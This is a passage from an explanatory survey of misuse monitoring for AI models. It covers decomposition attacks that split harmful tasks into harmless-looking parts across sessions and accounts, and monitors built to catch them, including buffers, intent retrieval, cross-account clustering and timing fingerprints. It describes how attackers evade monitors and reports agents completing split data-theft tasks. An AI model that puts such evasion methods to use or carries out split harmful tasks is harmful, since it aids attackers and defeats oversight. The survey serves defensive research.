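| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

In one of the two methods that used the weak model alone, it split the task in the same way and did both parts itself. Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time this way, so the gain came from the second model and not just from the splitting. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks, but a lenient judge is unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent.

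The differences also show why uplift shouldn't be treated as a property of a conversation. Opus did the same kind of harmless programming in every row, yet its contribution ranged from 4 to 39 points. The smaller Llama models apparently could make little use of the help, and Mixtral could already do many of the tasks without it. A provider that sees only the programming request cannot tell which of these cases applies.

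The baseline also keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open-weight models' safeguards are also much easier to remove. As weak models improve, they can do more alone, which lowers the uplift from a guarded model, but they can also make better use of its answers. Jones and colleagues expected the second effect to make combined misuse worse as both kinds of model improved. A guarded model's help can also last beyond the conversation. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that further training on a guarded model's harmless answers can make an open model better at harmful tasks.

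This is a harder problem for monitoring than the original combination argument. A stateful monitor could in principle collect all the parts that a user requested from one provider, but when the harmful part runs on the adversary's own computer, even the provider's complete records contain only the difficult, harmless part and may look just like a student's. Database administrators faced a milder form of this problem when users pooled their answers, because all the answers came from the same database.

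### Intent

Of the four definitions, only intent separates the student from the adversary, and it is close to how people ordinarily assign blame. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have acted wrongly, but the one who breaks in is more to blame. Neither the teacher nor a model has direct access to other people's intentions.

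Conversations contain some evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 is to refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. But adversaries can leave out the plan or claim a legitimate purpose, as the espionage group did when it posed as a security firm. AI Snake Oil argues that a provider can judge intent more reliably afterwards, when the account may have made hundreds of queries and an attack may show what they were for. Judging afterwards helps investigators, but it may come too late to protect the victims.

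*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using evidence from outside the conversation. The provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and release each one only to users with suitable credentials. An identity check costing under two dollars per user would be enough for moderate risks, while high-risk biology might require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. Honest users could only gain on questions that models now refuse to everyone, since they would have a way to get an answer.

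The provider would have to deny people without credentials some answers that models now give them. Some knowledge is indispensable to both harmless and harmful work, as Wybitul acknowledges, so no choice of categories would separate the two. A certificate shows what someone is qualified to do, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. If the adversary works in a certified laboratory and the student has no certificate, the system will answer only the adversary.

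## Detecting a split task in one user's history

A provider is most likely to notice a split task when the user sends every part from the same account, because its records then hold all the parts. The model itself can read the earlier parts if they are in the same conversation, but it usually has no memory of parts sent in separate sessions.

### How often models notice without help

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how often AI agents refuse split tasks when there is no separate monitor. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or tampering with audit records, set in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a messaging system. They gave each of seven agents every task whole, and then as three to nine smaller instructions written by another model. They cleared the conversation between instructions, so an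 agent could find traces of earlier instructions only in the company's files and databases.

Six of the agents, including those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 per cent of the split ones. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its instructions. Tasks averaged six instructions, so even a 17 per cent refusal rate means the agent declined only about 3 per cent of individual instructions, if refusals were independent. These agents fully completed at most 2.8 per cent of the whole tasks but 43 to 68 per cent of the split ones. For every agent, at least two thirds of the failures on split tasks were mistakes in carrying out the work, so more capable agents may well fail less often.

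A filter that judged one instruction at a time would have had little evidence of harm. Three such filters labelled about 97 per cent of the instructions harmless.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues tested questions instead of actions. To measure uplift, they needed questions that guarded models refuse and weak models cannot answer, but existing collections had hardly any. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of one leading set of questions about hazardous knowledge, so they had GPT-4.1 write more harmful versions of questions from that set. They kept a new question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About one in a hundred met these conditions, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

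A small unguarded model, Qwen2.5-7B, then split each biology question, sent the parts to a guarded model and worked out an answer from the replies. On its own, the small model did little better than guessing. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the guarded model received the whole question, the most effective of four kinds of jailbreak, or the parts.

| Guarded model | Whole question | Best jailbreak | Split question |
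|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the result for GPT-5 is clear. It resisted jailbreaks better than any other model in the table, yet it answered 48 per cent of the parts. Splitting seems to help by avoiding refusals, because it lowered accuracy on questions that a model would answer whole.

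The gain disappeared when a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, replaced Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-235B answered 73 per cent of the questions both with and without help from GPT-5.

### When the parts share a conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential monitor that rereads the conversation after each new message and estimates whether the tasks so far add up to a harmful goal. This takes more computing than checking each message once. In a conversation of 40 equally long messages, the monitor reads $1+2+\dots+40=820$ messages instead of 40, unless it can reuse some earlier work.

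In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors of this kind on 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from Chen and colleagues' dataset. The harmful tasks had a median of seven parts. The language model Gemma 4 turned each task into a full conversation in which an agent used simulated tools. The monitors scored messages from 1 to 10 and could flag at most 10 per cent of the harmless conversations.

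When Gemma 4 also acted as the monitor, reading only the agent's latest message caught 78 per cent of the harmful conversations, and the sequential monitor caught 96 per cent. The history clearly helps, but a monitor can still flag a harmful conversation at the wrong moment. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would come after the theft, but flagging the conversation at message 1 would interrupt a user who had done nothing wrong yet.

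Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal. The sequential monitor was on time in only 17 per cent of the harmful conversations. A version that scored only the agent's actions was on time in 43 per cent. A monitor that first picked out quotations from the conversation and then scored only those did best, at 50 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same conversations. With thresholds set on other conversations, timeliness fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

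Almost all the badly timed flags were too early, often because the monitor reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Many of the sequential monitor's early flags were on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, which a provider might welcome. Others would stop legitimate work. Audit Expert avoids this problem with sums because it refuses only a total that would complete a calculation.

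Pramod and colleagues also rewrote the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that scored actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the rewritten conversations. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but a provider that wants to know which users are attempting misuse might count them as successes.

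Other designs also try to find the critical turn. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads the history and the model's proposed reply, and blocks the earliest turn that would enable harm. *THRD* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the earlier turns progress towards a harmful goal. It also assesses each reply after the user has received it and uses that assessment at the next turn.

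*Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of the individual turns, though simpler, cannot be sufficient. If ten turns score 0.2 for suspicion and two score 0.9, the average is 0.32. Another twenty turns at 0.2 would lower it to 0.24, although the user would still have the answers from the two suspicious turns. Chen and colleagues found that monitors that read the whole conversation also recognised a harmful goal less well when unrelated harmless tasks separated its parts.

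### When the parts are spread over sessions

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that all these monitors need access to the history that the parts share. If the user starts a new session for each part, the provider has to check the account's earlier queries as well as the current conversation, and there may be far too many queries for a monitor to reread every time.

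Brown and colleagues first tested how well a monitor could detect harmful queries when it saw each query alone. They measured the probability that it scores a random harmful query higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small open classifier, scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was hard because the harmless queries were also parts of split questions on hazardous subjects, taken from the set that models answer freely.

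The simplest way to add history is a rolling window, in which the monitor reads the account's most recent queries. Brown and colleagues assumed the monitor could read about 30 at a time. The window worked well when a large share of the queries were harmful, but harmless queries could push the harmful ones out of it. If an account has sent 400 queries and 20 of them serve a harmful goal, a window of 30 contains 1.5 of the 20 on average.

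Their alternative was a buffer that keeps the most suspicious queries, however old they are:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each query on its own.
2. The system keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring queries.
3. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.
4. If so, the system refuses the user's further requests.

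In the example with 400 queries, about six of the 20 harmful ones would reach the buffer, by a rough calculation. This assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless queries follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give Llama Guard's 0.76. Six related queries out of 30 are much easier to notice than one or two. The extra storage and computation are modest, since the provider stores a few queries per user and runs the language model once more for each new query.

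With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the buffer raised the probability of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small trained classifier, the buffer raised it only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because noticing a pattern across 30 queries takes a more capable model.

Brown and colleagues also varied how many harmless queries surrounded each harmful one. The table shows precision, the percentage of flags that were correct, when the threshold is set to catch 90 per cent of harmful cases.

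| Harmful share of queries | Scoring single queries | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

More than four fifths of the buffer's flags were wrong in every row, but its precision hardly changed as harmful queries became rarer. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the buffer copes well with harmless queries, which is doubtful because the two columns measure different things: single-query scoring flags queries, while the buffer flags users. The buffer's precision therefore also depends on the share of test users who were harmful, which the paper does not give. The evaluation describes users with at most 400 past queries. If that limit also applies to the last row, at least nine in ten of the supposedly harmful users had sent no harmful query, and a monitor could catch 90 per cent of them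 only by flagging almost everyone. The buffer's precision may then be little more than the share of harmful users. Brown and colleagues also report that mixing in harmless queries can still greatly increase false alarms for every classifier they tried.

Harmless queries cannot confuse Audit Expert in this way, because later totals cannot cancel what earlier totals imply. The buffer is harder to confuse than the rolling window, since only a more suspicious query can displace one it already holds. But it still relies on harmful queries looking more suspicious individually. If the parts of a split task look like ordinary requests, the buffer will fill with whichever harmless queries happen to score highest.

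### Retrieving past queries by intent

A monitor could instead look for past queries that seem to belong to the same project as the new one, whether or not they look suspicious. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*.

They first showed why refusals are not enough. They gave eight models five neutral-sounding questions derived from each of 600 harmful goals. The models answered without any refusal 90 per cent of the time, and in another 7 per cent of cases they partly refused but still provided something useful. GPT-5.2 did this most often, in 19 per cent of its answers, yet its combined answers received the highest average score for usefulness to the harmful goal. The judges, which were other language models, gave most answers top marks, so the exact ranking is not very reliable, but a partial refusal evidently does not stop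 a user from collecting what they need.

The defence has three steps:

1. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each past query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the provider stores the vectors.
2. The encoder does the same for a new query. The system compares this vector with all the stored ones and retrieves the few past queries whose vectors point in the most similar direction.
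3. A language model reads the new query together with the retrieved ones, infers the task they most likely serve, and decides whether that task is harmful. If they have no plausible common purpose, it treats them as harmless.

An ordinary encoder gives similar vectors to queries on the same topic, but the parts of a split task may be on different topics. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a user asks about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale marketplaces. All four queries could help someone sell fake concert tickets.

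Liao and colleagues therefore trained an encoder on tasks that had already been split into parts. Each training batch contains two parts, $x_i$ and $x_i'$, from each of 256 tasks. In its basic form, the training increases the fraction

$$\frac{e^{s(x_i,x_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,x_j')/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The numerator grows when two parts of the same task have similar vectors, and the denominator shrinks when parts of different tasks have dissimilar ones. The final version adds more comparisons between different tasks to the denominator.

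They tested the encoder on 334 new tasks, half of them harmful, with an average of six parts each. Another model had reworded every part so that the encoder could not rely on shared phrases. On average, the trained encoder's ten closest matches for a query included 65 per cent of the other parts of its task. The same encoder without this training found 53 per cent, and the best off-the-shelf alternative, which was more than 25 times larger, found 59 per cent. Training for intent helps, but similarity of topic is already enough to find more than half of the parts, presumably because the parts of most tasks share a subject.

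Llama 3.1 8B recognised 50 per cent of the queries from harmful tasks when given one retrieved query and 77 per cent when given five. With five, it also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the queries from harmless tasks. When Liao and colleagues replaced the retrieved queries with five that actually belonged to the same task, it recognised 78 per cent of the harmful-task queries, so better retrieval would have made little difference. A larger judge, Qwen3 14B, was more cautious. It flagged 3.5 per cent of the queries from harmless tasks but recognised only 59 per cent of those from harmful ones.

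These rates are per query, and a user working on a project sends several. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 9 per cent would flag 43 per cent of harmless six-part projects at least once. The true figure is probably lower, since queries from the same project tend to retrieve one another and so receive similar verdicts, but it would still be too high for a provider to block users automatically.

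Liao and colleagues then added 50,000 real user queries to the stored ones to see whether the encoder could still find the right matches. The closest match belonged to the same task 96 per cent of the time, so unrelated queries had little effect. The share fell to 77 per cent when they also added five similar queries from different tasks for each query. When they combined these with parts of 24 competing tasks, the five encoders they compared found a correct closest match for only 51 to 62 per cent of the harmful queries.

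A single user's history is usually much smaller than 50,000 queries, which should make retrieval easier. But a security engineer's history may consist almost entirely of similar queries from different projects, which are the ones the encoder has trouble telling apart. The method does not use account names, so a provider could also apply it to queries from many accounts.

### What a low score leaves open

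Audit Expert permits a total only after proving that no one can calculate an individual salary by adding and subtracting the totals released so far. A low score from a monitor carries no such guarantee. The user may be harmless, or the buffer may have dropped an important query, the encoder may have failed to retrieve it, or the judge may have underestimated its significance. A benchmark can measure how often such errors occur, but only for attacks like those it contains. Pramod and colleagues warn that good performance on their benchmark is not evidence of robustness against someone deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

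A high score is also uncertain, because a monitor may retrieve queries from unrelated projects and infer a harmful plan that the user never had. No calculation can confirm or rule out such a plan, whereas Audit Expert, when it refuses to release a sum, can show the calculation that would have revealed a salary. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this danger and present their method as a way to select cases for closer examination, not as a complete defence.

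## Detecting one campaign across many accounts

A monitor that searches one account's history can find only what that account has sent. If an adversary splits a task into forty parts and sends each from a different account, each account's history contains only one relevant query. Adversaries can get many accounts. According to Anthropic, the operators who distilled Claude in the summer of 2026 had more than 3,500.

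*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the help each account receives across sessions. Specialists first list the components of each harmful project. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and notes which components they contain. The system adds these to the account's inventory and flags the account once the inventory contains a set fraction of any project's components. In a test on 336 scenarios, the system caught 75 per cent of the attacks, compared with 45 per cent for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95 per cent of its flags were correct.

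Unlike a rolling window, such an inventory does not lose earlier entries as harmless sessions accumulate. But an adversary who collected the three phishing components through three accounts would leave three inventories with one component each. Isak and Dressman assume that adversaries use one account, and suggest that future systems pool evidence by payment method, device or internet address. Pooling evidence this way would not have helped much against the hacktivist who used stolen access keys, because each key belonged to a different innocent customer.

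Queries from the same campaign often mention the same target, software or files, and may share a style because one person or program wrote them. A provider may be able to find a campaign by grouping similar queries from all accounts, even without knowing who sent them.

Anthropic was already detecting campaigns across accounts in 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which a model summarises each conversation, an encoder turns the summary into a vector, and a standard algorithm clusters the vectors. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts had used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play.

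Clio is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, and staff review suspicious clusters before Anthropic bans anyone. But it analyses past conversations in batches, so an adversary may have all the answers before anyone looks. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, so it could miss a campaign of forty conversations among millions.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

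The stateful monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published in May 2026 groups requests as they come in, so it can act before the adversary has finished. It processes each request about cybersecurity as follows:

1. A monitor reads the request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An encoder turns the request into a vector.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster and assigns the request to the nearest ones.
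4. Each cluster stores its suspicious items, along with their scores and the sessions they came from.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious items and decides whether to allow the request.

In the earlier example, three accounts list an organisation's machines, test a login and export a table. Each request might score 0.3, too low for a standard monitor to block. If all three name the same servers, they will probably fall into the same cluster. The third may then push the cluster over the threshold for review, in which case the language model receives all three together.

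The model is instructed to check first whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Similar offensive steps in different sessions count for much more than repetition within one session. The model should refuse if several sessions together reveal a coherent attack, or if a single request contains a concrete harmful step, such as extracting data, and the earlier activity was already suspicious. It should not refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or a hacking competition.

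Brown and colleagues acknowledge in these instructions that the policy is deliberately cautious and may block legitimate defensive work. The emphasis on several sessions creates a particular risk for security teams. If five engineers test their employer's network from five accounts, their sessions will contain related offensive steps, just as a campaign's would.

Assigning new requests to existing clusters takes much less computation than clustering all the traffic again. With 2,000 clusters, each new request requires 2,000 vector comparisons. Rebuilding the clusters by comparing every pair of centres would take almost two million, and comparing every pair of stored requests would take far more. In Brown and colleagues' measurements, both the computation needed to assign a request and the amount of stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

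The language model that analyses requests across accounts uses the most compute, but the system rarely calls it. The added delay was negligible for about 99 per cent of traffic. Requests that trigger a review take longer, including any from honest users whose work resembles an attack.

### What it caught in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built a system that carries out realistic distributed attacks. A supervising model splits a cybersecurity exercise into small jobs, gives each to a separate worker model and combines the results, much as the espionage group's framework had done. Each exercise asks for a hidden piece of text that only a successful attack reveals, so success is easy to check. A standard monitor caught these distributed attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack by AI agents.

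The weaker of two supervising models, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises alone. With ten workers running on the stronger GPT-5.2, it solved 37 per cent when it disguised the jobs as ordinary engineering and 40 per cent when it did not. The other supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90 per cent both alone and when it gave workers disguised jobs. The distributed attack therefore helps most when the adversary's own model is weak, and a monitor that stopped it would have done little to hold back someone using GLM-5.

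Brown and colleagues then mixed the attacks into simulated traffic at two ratios of harmless to harmful conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
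| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor's advantage is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85 per cent of campaigns, the standard monitor would falsely flag about 2,450 of 27,200 harmless conversations, more than twice the stateful monitor's 1,170.

More harmless traffic makes the task harder for both. At the lower ratio, the stateful monitor could reach 85 per cent recall with a false positive rate of roughly 2.8 per cent, judging by the range in the table. At the higher ratio, the false positive rate for the same recall was 4.30 per cent, with ten times as many harmless conversations. False flags per harmful conversation therefore rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 0.28 to 4.3.

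Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage also narrows when there is far more harmless traffic. The table does not show this directly, since the gap in recall is about nine percentage points at the lower ratio and eleven at the higher one, though the false positive rates differ. A large provider probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the results at these two ratios may make the monitor look better than it would in practice. Brown and colleagues write that it works best when the provider can first filter out most of the harmless traffic, for instance by sending only cybersecurity requests to the clusters.

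The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier, as measured by the number of harmful steps an adversary completed before detection, excluding the slowest 1 per cent of cases. At the higher ratio, this number was 25.4 for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Part of the reduction may be due to the choice of threshold, since a monitor that flags more readily also tends to flag sooner, and the stateful monitor's recall here was 85.0 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for the standard one. Even so, some adversaries would have received answers to two dozen harmful requests before the stateful monitor stopped them.

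### Two months of red-teaming

Attackers who know about a monitor will adapt to it, so Brown and colleagues asked six people to red-team (deliberately attack) successive versions of it for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments and clear its memory of their earlier attempts, which a real adversary normally could not do. They worked on exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but gpt-oss-120b generally could not, so that a success would show what the stronger model had contributed.

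The exercise revealed two weaknesses. First, evidence from one campaign could be split among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues then assigned each request to a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Second, ambiguous items stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms about honest users. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining items by suspicion and shows the language model only those at the top.

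Some attacks were designed to mislead the language model that reads the clusters. The defence caught these in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82 per cent. It also caught all 29 sessions in which the red-teamers split a task within a single conversation.

More surprisingly, the monitor also helped against standard jailbreaks, which do not involve splitting a task. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, and the red-teamers reused variants even after switching to a new user ID. The variants gathered in the same clusters, so the language model could process a series of attempts together, where a standard monitor would have processed only one. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Additional text within a single conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

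This finding may depend on how the exercise worked. Six people who make 100,000 attempts leave many variants. An adversary who bought a jailbreak, or developed one on another provider's model, could start with a finished version and leave much less evidence.

Brown and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, since an adversary who tries hard enough to hide can still conceal evidence and complete parts of a task. Using simulated traffic adds uncertainty, because real campaigns may vary more internally than those produced by one attack system, and real customers may resemble one another more than simulated ones do.

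### Grouping by intent

No independent replication of the monitor appears to have been published by early December 2026, but researchers have tested related methods. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that a provider sees only a stream of anonymous queries. Their system compares each new query with all the stored ones, using an encoder trained to place queries that serve the same harmful goal close together and harmless queries far from them. If any earlier query is close enough, the system blocks the new one. A second encoder, without this training, detects near-repetitions of earlier queries. The system applies the earlier decision to these, so that it does not block a popular harmless question each time someone asks it.

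TwinGate caught at least one part of more than 76 per cent of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. When it intervened, the first block came on average at the 2.65th part, after the adversary had received between one and two answers. Sun and colleagues also tried requiring three close matches instead of one before blocking. The average first block then came at the 4.11th part, and recall fell from 77 to 51 per cent because many of the split tasks were over before enough evidence had accumulated.

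TwinGate performed much worse with an ordinary encoder in place of the trained one. Liao and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from training for intent. Training may matter more for TwinGate because it blocks queries based on a single match, with no language model to check whether the match makes sense.

The test may also have been easier than detection in practice. The harmful goals came from safety benchmarks, while the harmless multi-part tasks came from collections of general instructions, so the encoder could have done well partly by learning which subjects are dangerous. A harder test would include many harmless projects on the same subjects as the harmful goals, such as a chemistry course or a security audit.

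Storage also limits how far back the system can look. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about six million queries. At the system's top speed of around 1,700 queries per second, that memory would fill in about an hour, but an adversary can wait days between the parts of a harmful goal. Sun and colleagues therefore merge similar old queries into one representative vector. Detection remained almost as good when the memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic, even though they spaced the parts of each goal as far apart as possible.

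### When ordinary users look coordinated

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how far queries alone can link accounts. The test campaigns aimed to copy a model's abilities, so most of their queries were harmless questions, such as mathematics problems. Khilar hid these queries among weekly records of real users' ChatGPT conversations and looked for groups of accounts whose interests had shifted in the same direction.

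Ordinary users also behave alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send the same template from several accounts. A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. Suppose that a group whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as the campaign's appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks. If a monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

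$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign})\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

Comparing accounts does not help a monitor detect a campaign when honest groups of accounts look the same. If such a group appears every other week and false alarms are limited to 1 per cent of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 2 per cent of the time.

Three related detectors, tested on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to design them, caught 86 to 100 per cent of campaigns built from a public set of mathematics problems, with false alarms in about 2 per cent of cases. But the campaigns' accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts under observation, a far larger share than any real provider would face. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

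In one experiment, recall fell from 100 per cent to zero as the campaign's share of accounts fell from 20 to 0.5 per cent. Yet when Khilar gave the detector the correct group of accounts, the group scored above the alarm threshold at every size. The detector missed small campaigns because it could not identify which accounts to combine. Starting from 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, an investigator could recover at least 96 per cent of them, but this result assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds.

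These results look worse than those of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor caught two thirds of campaigns when only about one conversation in a hundred was harmful, but they are not directly comparable because one study counts accounts and the other counts conversations. A more important difference is that fragments of a cyberattack often look slightly suspicious, so the monitor can accumulate evidence across requests, whereas a mathematics problem provides no such evidence. Clustering across accounts therefore seems most promising for campaigns whose individual requests are at least a little unusual.

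A provider can also skip the search for a group. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether a whole window of mixed traffic from many users differs from past harmless traffic. An alarm indicates that the traffic has changed, but investigators still have to find the accounts responsible.

### Linking accounts by timing

The timing of requests can link accounts regardless of what they ask. In a second study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) looked for signs that one program was distributing work among many accounts. Suppose eight processes share forty accounts, and each process waits for an answer before sending its next request. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of requests in progress stays steady and never exceeds eight.

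If $X_i$ is the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress, the ratio

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

measures this steadiness. For independent users, $R$ is about 1. If each of the eight processes is waiting for an answer three quarters of the time and picks an account at random for every request, $R$ is only about 0.25.

Khilar added simulated campaigns to real records from a public AI service with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method needed 20 minutes of data to rank the rest. For four common ways of distributing requests, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one with probability 0.94 to 1.00. Finding a campaign with no known accounts to start from was much harder, and the frozen method failed in all three one-hour records.

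It did find a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If a program had assigned the requests at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14, so the accounts were almost certainly taking turns. Khilar does not know who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern.

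Khilar quotes one AI provider's description of "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and of tools for identifying coordinated activity, but the provider has not explained how they work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any deployed system resembles Brown and colleagues' monitor, or how often it mistakes an honest company's accounts for a campaign. With ten honest groups for every campaign, if a method flagged both at the same rate, ten of every eleven groups it flagged would be honest. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to expand an investigation only after other evidence has tied some of the accounts to misuse.

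## Detecting attempts to copy a model

Khilar recommends waiting for other evidence, but investigators of a model extraction campaign may never find it, because someone who wants to copy a model can stick to questions that its owner is happy to answer.

Ordinary answers can reveal a whole model, as a very small one illustrates. Suppose a lender charges for access to a formula that scores loan applicants by income and debts, and a rival submits three applications.

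| Income (thousands) | Debts (thousands) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 |

If the rival knows that the formula is linear, the first two scores show that each extra thousand of income adds half a point. The first and third show that each extra thousand of debt takes away one point. The formula must therefore be

$$\text{score}=30+0.5\times\text{income}-\text{debts},$$

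and the rival never has to pay for another score. A linear formula with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ well-chosen queries to copy.

Audit Expert does the same arithmetic for salaries, and an auditor could easily work out that the third score reveals the whole formula. But to protect the formula, the auditor would have to refuse every customer a third score, and the lender earns its money by selling scores.

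A large language model contains far too many numbers for a rival to solve for them all this way, so the rival distils it by training another model, the student, on its answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than a hundred papers on stealing models and defending them, and finds that the vast majority of the attacks train a substitute model. Some attackers want fidelity, a copy that agrees with the original even where the original is wrong, while others want accuracy, a copy that does the task well. A rival AI developer presumably cares mostly about accuracy, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing questions, since many different sets of programming problems can teach programming.

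Distillation can also be legitimate. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Their prompts could be identical to a rival's, so a monitor cannot tell from the text who has permission.

Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt it saw in extraction campaigns, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any bank might send such a prompt. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

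### Do the queries look natural?

Early detectors looked for queries that no ordinary customer would send. The best known is PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, when people worried mostly about attacks on image classifiers. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier query from the same client that received the same label. If a client sends ordinary photographs, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks of the time altered earlier images in small, regular steps to make new queries, so the distances bunched together. PRADA applies a standard statistical test to the distances and raises an alarm when they depart too far from a bell curve.

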